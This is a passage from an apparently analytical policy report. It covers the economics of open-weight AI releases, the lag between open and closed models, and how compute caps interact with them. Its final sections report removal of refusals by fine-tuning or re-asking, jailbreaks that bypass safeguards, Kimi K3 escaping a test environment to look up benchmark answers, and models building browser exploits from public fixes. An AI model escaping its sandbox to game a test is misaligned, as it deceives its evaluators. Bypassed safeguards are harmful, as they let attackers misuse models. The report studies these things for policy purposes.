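The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but the losses fell on different companies. Taboga argues that R1's low reported training cost made investors doubt how many chips the industry would need, while K3 was news about competition because its prices were near those of the closed models. The biggest losers after K3 were Zhipu and MiniMax, which also sold near-frontier models but had little else to sell. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses outside AI, barely moved.

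Taboga does not claim to have measured the effect of either release. Both windows fell during earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet public, so their figures come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them as badly as K3 did. And when the July window closed, Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights but had not yet done so, so investors were reacting to a strong new competitor that intended to publish its model rather than to the publication itself.

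Even so, the size of Zhipu's fall gives some reason to doubt that open weights will weaken incumbents. Zhipu had supplied the best open-weight model before K3. If open releases mainly hurt other open developers, fewer companies could afford to keep releasing models, while incumbents are protected by their broader businesses.

### Openness and price in theory

Moonshot's licence shows that a developer can release its model openly and still charge for it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer might choose both the degree of openness and the price in a market with three companies. An incumbent sets a fee and decides how much to disclose about its model. A deployer adapts the model for its own customers. In a later period, an entrant offers a rival model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

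Openness affects the incumbent in two ways. It makes the model easier to adapt, so the deployer uses it more, but some of the published information and tools also make the entrant's model easier to adapt. Meanwhile the deployer learns from experience with the incumbent's model, which is a reason to stay. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

| Strategy | Learning | Fee | Openness | What happens later |
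|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | The deployer switches to the entrant |
| Defend | Stronger | High | Restricted | The deployer stays |
| Dominate | Strongest | Low | Higher than under Defend, but partial | The deployer stays |

Surprisingly, a law that requires full openness can leave society worse off, which Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". Under the Dominate strategy, the incumbent charges a low fee at first because it expects to keep the deployer and earn money from it later. If the law makes switching so attractive that the incumbent will lose the deployer anyway, it has no reason to keep the fee low. It raises the fee, and the deployer adapts and uses the model less in the first period.

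The trap depends on experience that does not carry over to another model, so it can disappear if the deployer can reuse most of what it learned. Some reuse seems possible in practice, since Moonshot's service accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats and customers don't have to rewrite all their software. They would still have to test K3 on their own tasks and adjust their instructions.

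The theory also implies that if a government subsidises small companies' cost of running open models, a developer that controls the fee can respond by raising it, in some cases by more than the subsidy. Freely licensed weights would prevent this because any host could undercut the developer, but K3's licence gives Moonshot back some control over the fee.

The analysis assumes that the underlying model's quality is fixed, which fits a market under a strict cap better than the market of 2026. But it includes only one deployer and one entrant, and it treats openness as a general supply of information rather than specifically as downloadable weights. It is a good reason to consider prices when designing a release requirement, but it does not predict the requirement's effects.

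### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. A developer has to recover the cost of training from the difference between what it charges and what it pays to run the model. If someone else gives away a model nearly as good, competition between the companies that host it can remove most of that difference. Investors who expect this have less reason to fund the next model.

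The growth of the leading closed developers is the most obvious evidence against the claim that free models are destroying the income from closed ones. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Expert forecasters had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June was about $300 million, according to Taboga, or about 0.3% of the two companies' combined revenue.

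Use of the four leading American developers' closed models on OpenRouter also grew, from 0.34 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, even though their share of the total fell sharply. Competition may have made the incumbents work faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3, within days of K3's launch, although it must have started training Opus 5 long before.

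These figures don't refute Ball. Revenue might have grown even faster without open models, and investors care more about future profits than present sales. The open models of 2025 and 2026 mostly trailed the best closed ones, so incumbents could charge for the difference. An open model that matched theirs and was easy to run would be a harder test for them.

Ball's mechanism is easier to see among the open developers. Moonshot's hosting clause and Alibaba's closed flagship model are both attempts to recover training costs that a fully free release would not. His argument may therefore explain why companies stop releasing the weights of their best models better than it explains what happens to OpenAI or Anthropic.

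A compute cap would weaken the argument considerably by limiting what developers can spend on a training run. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3 and the rental price it assumed, a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.6 million, which a developer could recover with a very small profit on each task. A run at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.6 billion, so the developer would need substantial margins or another source of income.

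People who support a cap to slow the development of more powerful AI might also welcome lower investment in it. But a cap would not limit spending on experiments, better training methods or safety research. If developers had to publish every model at the cap, they would lose part of the return on that work as soon as they used it in a model. They could keep their methods secret, as most do now, but not the model itself. Delaying compulsory release would preserve some of the incentive to invest, but it would also give incumbents a period in which only they could sell the model.

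A low cap would probably also lead developers to use fewer active parameters, which would make their models cheaper to run per token. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, however, would leave room for models much larger than K3, since a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters could train on 1,600 trillion tokens within it.

Even a low cap might not make models cheap to run, because it counts only training compute. A developer could add more experts without activating more of them for each token, which would increase the memory needed to host the model but not the FLOP counted under the cap. It could also train the model to reason at greater length, which would raise the cost of each task, as K3's wordiness already does. Both changes would favour companies with large, busy data centres, many of which belong to incumbents or their investors.

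## The lag between open and closed models, and what a cap would do to it

Estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. The leading closed developers are ahead partly because they can train with more computing power and partly because they have better methods. A cap on training compute would limit their computing power but not their methods, so it could shrink their lead without eliminating it.

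### How to measure a lag

If you plot the scores of the best closed model and the best open-weight model over time, both lines climb in steps. The horizontal distance between them is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in capability on a given day.

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. From January 2023 to October 2025, open models reached a given score an average of 3.5 months after closed models, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores at a given time was 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's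 126.

Epoch AI used a slightly different procedure for 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the two models as matched if the open one scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points.

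Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. He measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December, it was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

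Mozilla measured the lag using the length of tasks that models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Its September 2026 edition put the lag at 4.4 months. The task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

The lag can also be measured on individual benchmarks, as the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score, such as 50 per cent, and the release of the first open model to reach it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is about 4.3 months for any score that o1-preview was the first closed model to reach and R1 the first open one. In the spring of 2026, about 110 such measurements on 17 benchmarks showed open models four to six months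 behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones.

| Estimate | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Threshold crossings, nine public tests | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Threshold crossings, eight private tests | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
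| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they define the lag differently. Epoch AI's four-month estimate would become six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model. The measurement date also matters, because the lag grows by one day every day until the next good open release. That is why K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 to 93 days over a 29-day period.

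Threshold crossings can only include gaps that an open model has already closed. They show the age of the closed models that open ones now match, but not how long today's closed leaders will stay ahead.

The choice of tests can matter more than any of this. At its release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by Raschka's count and level with the best closed model by Epoch AI's. Cloutier and colleagues credit it only with closing the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Their composite sets each period's best result to 100 and scores the other models against it. The tests change from period to period, which avoids judging new models by old tests that all of them pass, but four tests is a small sample.

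The questions in public tests, and often the answers, are on the web and can end up in training data. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a particular test without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for public ones, so its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low.

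The estimate of eight to ten months from private tests could be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosts, where a faulty setup can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which may have made closed models look better than they were. But the lag in everyday work might be longer than on any test, because developers train for the kinds of task that appear in tests, including private ones, and closed developers learn more from paying customers. The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking.

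All of these figures compare publicly available models. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but gave developers access only in April 2025, so measuring the lag from the release date leaves out four months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI also had an unreleased model that predicted text much better than GPT-6.2. A closed developer can use such a model in its own research long before rivals can compare their models with it.

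A lag of three to four months is therefore probably optimistic for the open-weight remedy. About six to ten months seems plausible for abilities that are hard to tune for.

### Splitting the lead into compute and methods

The lag alone doesn't tell us what a cap would do, because it combines the effects of computing power and methods. Researchers often separate them with the idea of effective compute:

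effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods

A developer whose methods are twice as efficient gets as much from 10²⁴ FLOP as another gets from 2 × 10²⁴. If C is training compute and A is efficiency, the leader's advantage over a follower is:

advantage = (C of leader ÷ C of follower) × (A of leader ÷ A of follower)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log advantage = log (ratio of compute) + log (ratio of efficiency)

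Without a cap, both terms usually favour the leader. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a trend in which the compute of the largest training runs grew 4.5 times a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5 a year. A follower four months behind on both counts then faces an advantage of about 2.4:

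13.5^(4/12) ≈ 2.4

Now suppose a cap takes effect that both developers can afford to reach. They train with the same compute, so the ratio of compute is one and its logarithm is zero. Only the methods differ:

3^(4/12) ≈ 1.4

With these illustrative numbers, the cap removes a bit more than half of the advantage on the logarithmic scale. The remaining advantage is about as much as an uncapped leader would gain in seven weeks.

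In this example, the follower still needs four months to match the leader's current model, but the gap in capability is smaller because everyone is improving more slowly. The lag in months alone therefore doesn't show a cap's effect on competition.

The example works only if the follower can afford a run at the cap. If it can't, the ratio of compute stays above one. The example also assumes that the follower's methods are four months behind, a guess made for convenience. A measured lag of four months might come from older methods, fewer chips or both.

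### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate is close to a long-run historical estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months per halving corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

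A newer experiment gives a lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or roughly 1.9 times per year.

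Their models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the lowest proposed cap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work better in large runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The rate near a cap could therefore be higher than 1.9. However, careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from plenty of mediocre text.

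Much higher figures come from comparing an early model at some level with a later one that reached the same level with less training compute. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a headline estimate of a factor of 60 per year. A commenter pointed out that the individual results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000, and suggested separate estimates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

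Epoch AI's data show why that distinction matters:

| Model | Release | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
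| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, released five and a half months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI marks the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but unless those estimates are very wrong, the open models used far less compute.

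The followers probably did well in these comparisons because catching up is easier than leading, not because they had better methods than the leaders. A follower knows what is possible and may learn from the leader's published ideas or, through distillation, from its outputs. The followers also had months of extra progress to draw on, and the leaders' released models did not include their newest methods.

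The next table shows, for each rate, what a four-month lead in methods would mean and how long better methods alone would take to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Advantage from a four-month lead | Time to offset ten times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (from Patel and Han) | 1.2 | 3.6 years |
| 2.8 (from Ho and colleagues) | 1.4 | 2.2 years |
| 3 (the example) | 1.4 | 2.1 years |
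| 60 (the catch-up estimate) | 3.9 | 7 months |

When methods improve quickly, a lead of a given length is worth more, but a newcomer can also make up for a shortage of compute sooner.

The large contribution of data in Patel and Han's experiment weakens the case for the open-weight remedy, because open releases usually omit the data recipe. A released model has the benefits of good data, but a follower who wants to train the next model has to assemble that data again.

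### Why a cap differs from a halt

If a cap is above the compute of every existing model, the leader reaches it first and then has to stop adding compute, while its followers can continue to add it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing at 4.5 times a year, would reach the cap about 18 months after the leader and would then be behind only in methods.

How many followers reach a cap depends on how high it is set. The open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot in the table above were trained with between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed all of them but ruled out GPT-5 and even the original GPT-4, which used 2.1 × 10²⁵. That cap would have immediately removed most of the leaders' compute advantage. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have affected any model in the table, and few developers could pay for a training run that large.

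If a halt instead leaves existing models in use and limits new runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, an incumbent's 10²⁵ FLOP model keeps its tenfold advantage in compute, however much a newcomer spends and however cheap chips become. Only better methods can close the gap, which would take about two years if they improved threefold each year. The incumbent could use that time to develop better methods of its own for small models.

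If the law also stopped research into training methods, or banned all further training, the capability gap between open and closed models would stay as it was on the day of the halt, and the lag in time would grow by a day every day.

Under a halt, releasing the weights of the oversized model would remove this part of the incumbent's advantage at once. Under a cap set above the frontier, a release would mostly speed up the loss of an advantage that competition could erode anyway, at least among developers rich enough to reach the cap. Releasing weights would therefore help competition most under a halt, where the law would otherwise preserve the incumbent's lead, but the released model would then be one that the law considers too dangerous for anyone to train again.

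### The access and performance effects under a cap

A cap would also change the two effects of more efficient training that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe. For example, a large developer might be able to afford 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one 10²⁵, in a year when training becomes three times as efficient and everybody learns the new methods.

Without a cap, a result that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP now takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so developers with a third of the small developer's budget can achieve it (the access effect). The performance effect raises the large developer's effective compute to 3 × 10²⁶ and the small developer's to 3 × 10²⁵. Both have better models than before, and the large developer still has ten times as much effective compute.

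A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't change the access effect. Both developers still benefit from the performance effect, since a model trained at the cap has three times the effective compute of one trained at the cap a year earlier. But they now have equal effective compute, and the large developer can't regain its lead by spending more.

The performance effect survives a cap, but it then favours whoever has the new methods first, rather than the developer with the largest training budget. If the large developer discovers them and keeps them secret, it alone gets the threefold gain until others work them out, and poorer developers must also wait for the access effect. A developer that publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, probably does more to reduce that advantage than one that publishes only weights.

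### What training compute leaves out

A single figure for training compute doesn't show how developers use it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The 22-point difference is almost three times the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

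Reinforcement learning counts towards training compute, but a small amount of it can improve a model a lot. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used about a fifth more compute in total for the updated R1 than for V3, and the score rose from 133 to 142. Two developers at the same cap could therefore produce models of very different capability if only one of them knew how to do reinforcement learning well.

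The advantage may also last longer than four months. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks whether the same advance in reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later. If so, a rich incumbent with excellent researchers needed about a year to get the full benefit of a technique whose existence was public. At the threefold annual rate, a one-year lead is worth a factor of three, compared with 1.4 for a four-month lead.

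Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar acceleration on three of four measures, around the time developers adopted reasoning models. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. Gains from post-training seem to depend on the right practice tasks, and companies with many customers have a good source of them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could come to dominate partly by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback.

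Inference compute adds to the gap between open and closed models after training. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 when it answered directly and 142.4 with the same weights when it could first reason for up to 32,000 tokens. That 4.4-point gain was more than half the average gap in that data, and a training cap would not limit it.

### AI that speeds up research

The calculation so far assumes that followers copy new methods after a fixed delay. The leader's advantage could grow if its research is getting faster, and AI may be speeding it up.

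*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions are at least a sign of how much Anthropic values its unpublished methods.

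Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration to AI. He argues that the true share is below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

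With ten times the research compute and the same labour, including work by AI, a developer would improve its methods about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45).

A cap on individual training runs limits neither labour nor research compute, so an incumbent could still extend its lead by improving its methods faster, even if the cap equalised training runs. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the incumbent's methods improve fourfold a year and the follower's threefold. An initial advantage of 1.4 would grow to 1.9 after a year and 3.4 after three.

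Open weights could help a little here. If everyone can download a model near the cap, followers get an AI researcher about as good as the one the leader is allowed to train, but they still need chips to run thousands of copies and test their ideas. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports rules restricting research compute. Such rules would also narrow this part of the gap more than a training cap would.

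### How much of the lead comes from methods?

The best recent evidence is the record of pre-training loss that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

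Two days later, METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. METR fitted two straight lines to the results, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and by about 17 per cent a year after it.

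Under ordinary scaling, progress should slow, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute. OpenAI must have increased its compute enormously, improved its methods, or both. The loss figures don't show which, because loss depends on effective compute, which combines the two.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and then made use of computing power it already had. METR should have included this as the default explanation, in gw's view.

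If gw is right, a cap would have blocked the increase in compute but not the accumulation of research. If a cap were later lifted or raised, incumbents with large research teams could have collected methods during the capped years and could then pull far ahead in the first large run.

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. This suggests that methods made up a considerably larger share of a leader's advantage in those years than the figure of about 42 per cent from the earlier illustrative rates. Pre-training has contributed much more in 2026, though the split between compute and methods is unknown.

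OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. The data also show one company's progress over time, not its lead over others. Open developers kept up surprisingly well during the same acceleration. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November.

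Loss could also be used to set a different kind of limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply.

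Unlike a cap on FLOP, a limit on loss would restrict the product of compute and efficiency, so a developer with better pre-training methods could reach the limit with less compute but could not go past it. The leader would lose its advantage in base models once others reached the limit, but it would keep its advantage in post-training, which might grow. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

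It would also be harder to enforce than a limit on FLOP. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their loss figures are not directly comparable. A regulator would need a common set of test documents and would have to keep them out of every developer's training data.

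## Why a capping regime might restrict open release

Governments that adopted a compute cap would do so because they feared what the most capable models could do, so they would probably see open release mainly as a danger and only secondarily as a help to competition. Three arguments favour restricting it. Nobody can recall weights after release. Users can train away a model's safeguards, and its developer can't see what they do with it. Further training can also make a model more capable than expected from its original training compute, which weakens the cap.

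### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

The developer of a closed model can look for signs of misuse, ban customers, repair weak safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw the model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The analysis points out that releasing a model's weights ends all of these options for good, because people can copy the weights and run them on private machines.

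Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. This training survives a download, but users can reverse it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI rewarded the company's own gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. The model stayed about as good at general science questions as before. Other researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo the existing techniques.

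Users often don't need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times. Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3, which Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

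Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but testers with no commercial stake found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the model 30 openly malicious requests, it refused most of them. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) with no malicious purpose stated. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The nonprofit SaferAI found no refusals on its own hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

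A model can also cause trouble without a malicious user. In August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin reported. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A closed developer that finds such a fault can correct the model for every customer at once, whereas an open developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

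### How further training weakens a cap

A compute cap makes sense only if training compute roughly predicts what a model can do. People who download a model trained at the cap can keep training it on their own chips. Aguirre's accounting rules would count that extra compute, but a regulator would first have to detect the training.

Further training can greatly increase what a model can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and has the same base model. On Moonshot AI's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained on all the available data solved 90.5 per cent. Moonshot reports that this ability rose steadily with the amount of post-training. A regulator who had measured K3's hacking skills in July and approved its release would have badly underestimated what a developer with Moonshot's skills and chips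 could make of it by October.

Few outsiders do, but the compute alone is within reach. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who can spend millions of dollars on chips. At the rental price and training speed in DeepSeek's report on V3, a million dollars buys about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than half of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap but less than a thousandth of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap. Even a small amount of extra training can matter. One pass over the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 took only about 10²¹ FLOP.

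However, extra training doesn't always help. OpenAI's researchers tried hard to make gpt-oss better at hacking and expected targeted gains in dangerous skills, but they achieved almost nothing. They attributed this partly to the extensive training the model had already had in carrying out tasks on its own. K3 evidently had much more room for improvement. A thoroughly post-trained model may therefore be safer for a regulator to approve than a raw base model with the same training compute, because the post-trained model's test results are closer to the most that anyone can get out of it. Favoring post-trained models would conflict with the open-weight remedy, since newcomers who want to build their own products would often prefer the raw base model.

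### Evidence on hacking

Testers know more about open models' hacking skills than about any other dangerous ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some suited to a technically minded beginner to others that need ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

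The institute also runs longer tests on simulated company networks. The test it describes in most detail requires 32 steps on a network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Together the two kinds of test give a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

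The simulated networks are easier targets than well-protected real ones because nobody is defending them and intruders aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open.

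CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with stronger closed models on two tests. ExploitBench asks a model to build exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and CTF-Archive consists of difficult security puzzles. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
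| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI ran these tests on versions of the closed models without the developers' outer safeguards, such as software that screens requests. Ordinary customers face those safeguards, so they would get less help with an attack than the table suggests. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 privately gets all of its ability. The closed models' lead is therefore smaller for an attacker than for a tester, and an attacker may even get more help from GLM-5.2.

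Open models improved quickly over the following months. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts after testers gave it initial access to the network, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. It was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Zhipu had trained it specifically to find security flaws. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

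Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier differ somewhat. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October. Fasano and colleagues compare the model to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kinds of tasks as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

### The Firefox test

Epoch AI's researchers also examined whether an open model could attack software that millions of people use. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before the corrected program reaches users. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, which used to take a lot of time and expertise.

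In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt and could use only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each time, it produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. The fastest success took 12 hours.

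A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation, which brought the total for Firefox to more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 per version. A criminal group would also have to pay some of that, but only once. The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from attacks that use better instructions or a stronger open model.

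The test supports restricting release less directly than it might seem, because the researchers paid for access to GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Zhipu itself, which could in principle have stopped them. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and no company's safeguards blocked it. A closed model with equally weak supervision would have been just as dangerous. However, a hosting company can improve its monitoring after reading the study, which is not possible for copies that people run privately.

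Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall. They recommend that software companies release updates faster and keep fixes private until they can deliver them. On 27 October, Mozilla released a version that fixed a second flaw the recent attacks had relied on.

### Evidence on biology

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei warned that AI could help someone make a biological weapon long before any defence was ready. Mozilla can send a repaired browser to its users within days, but against a new virus, people would have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade others to take it. Even the unusually fast American programme for COVID-19 vaccines was a huge undertaking.

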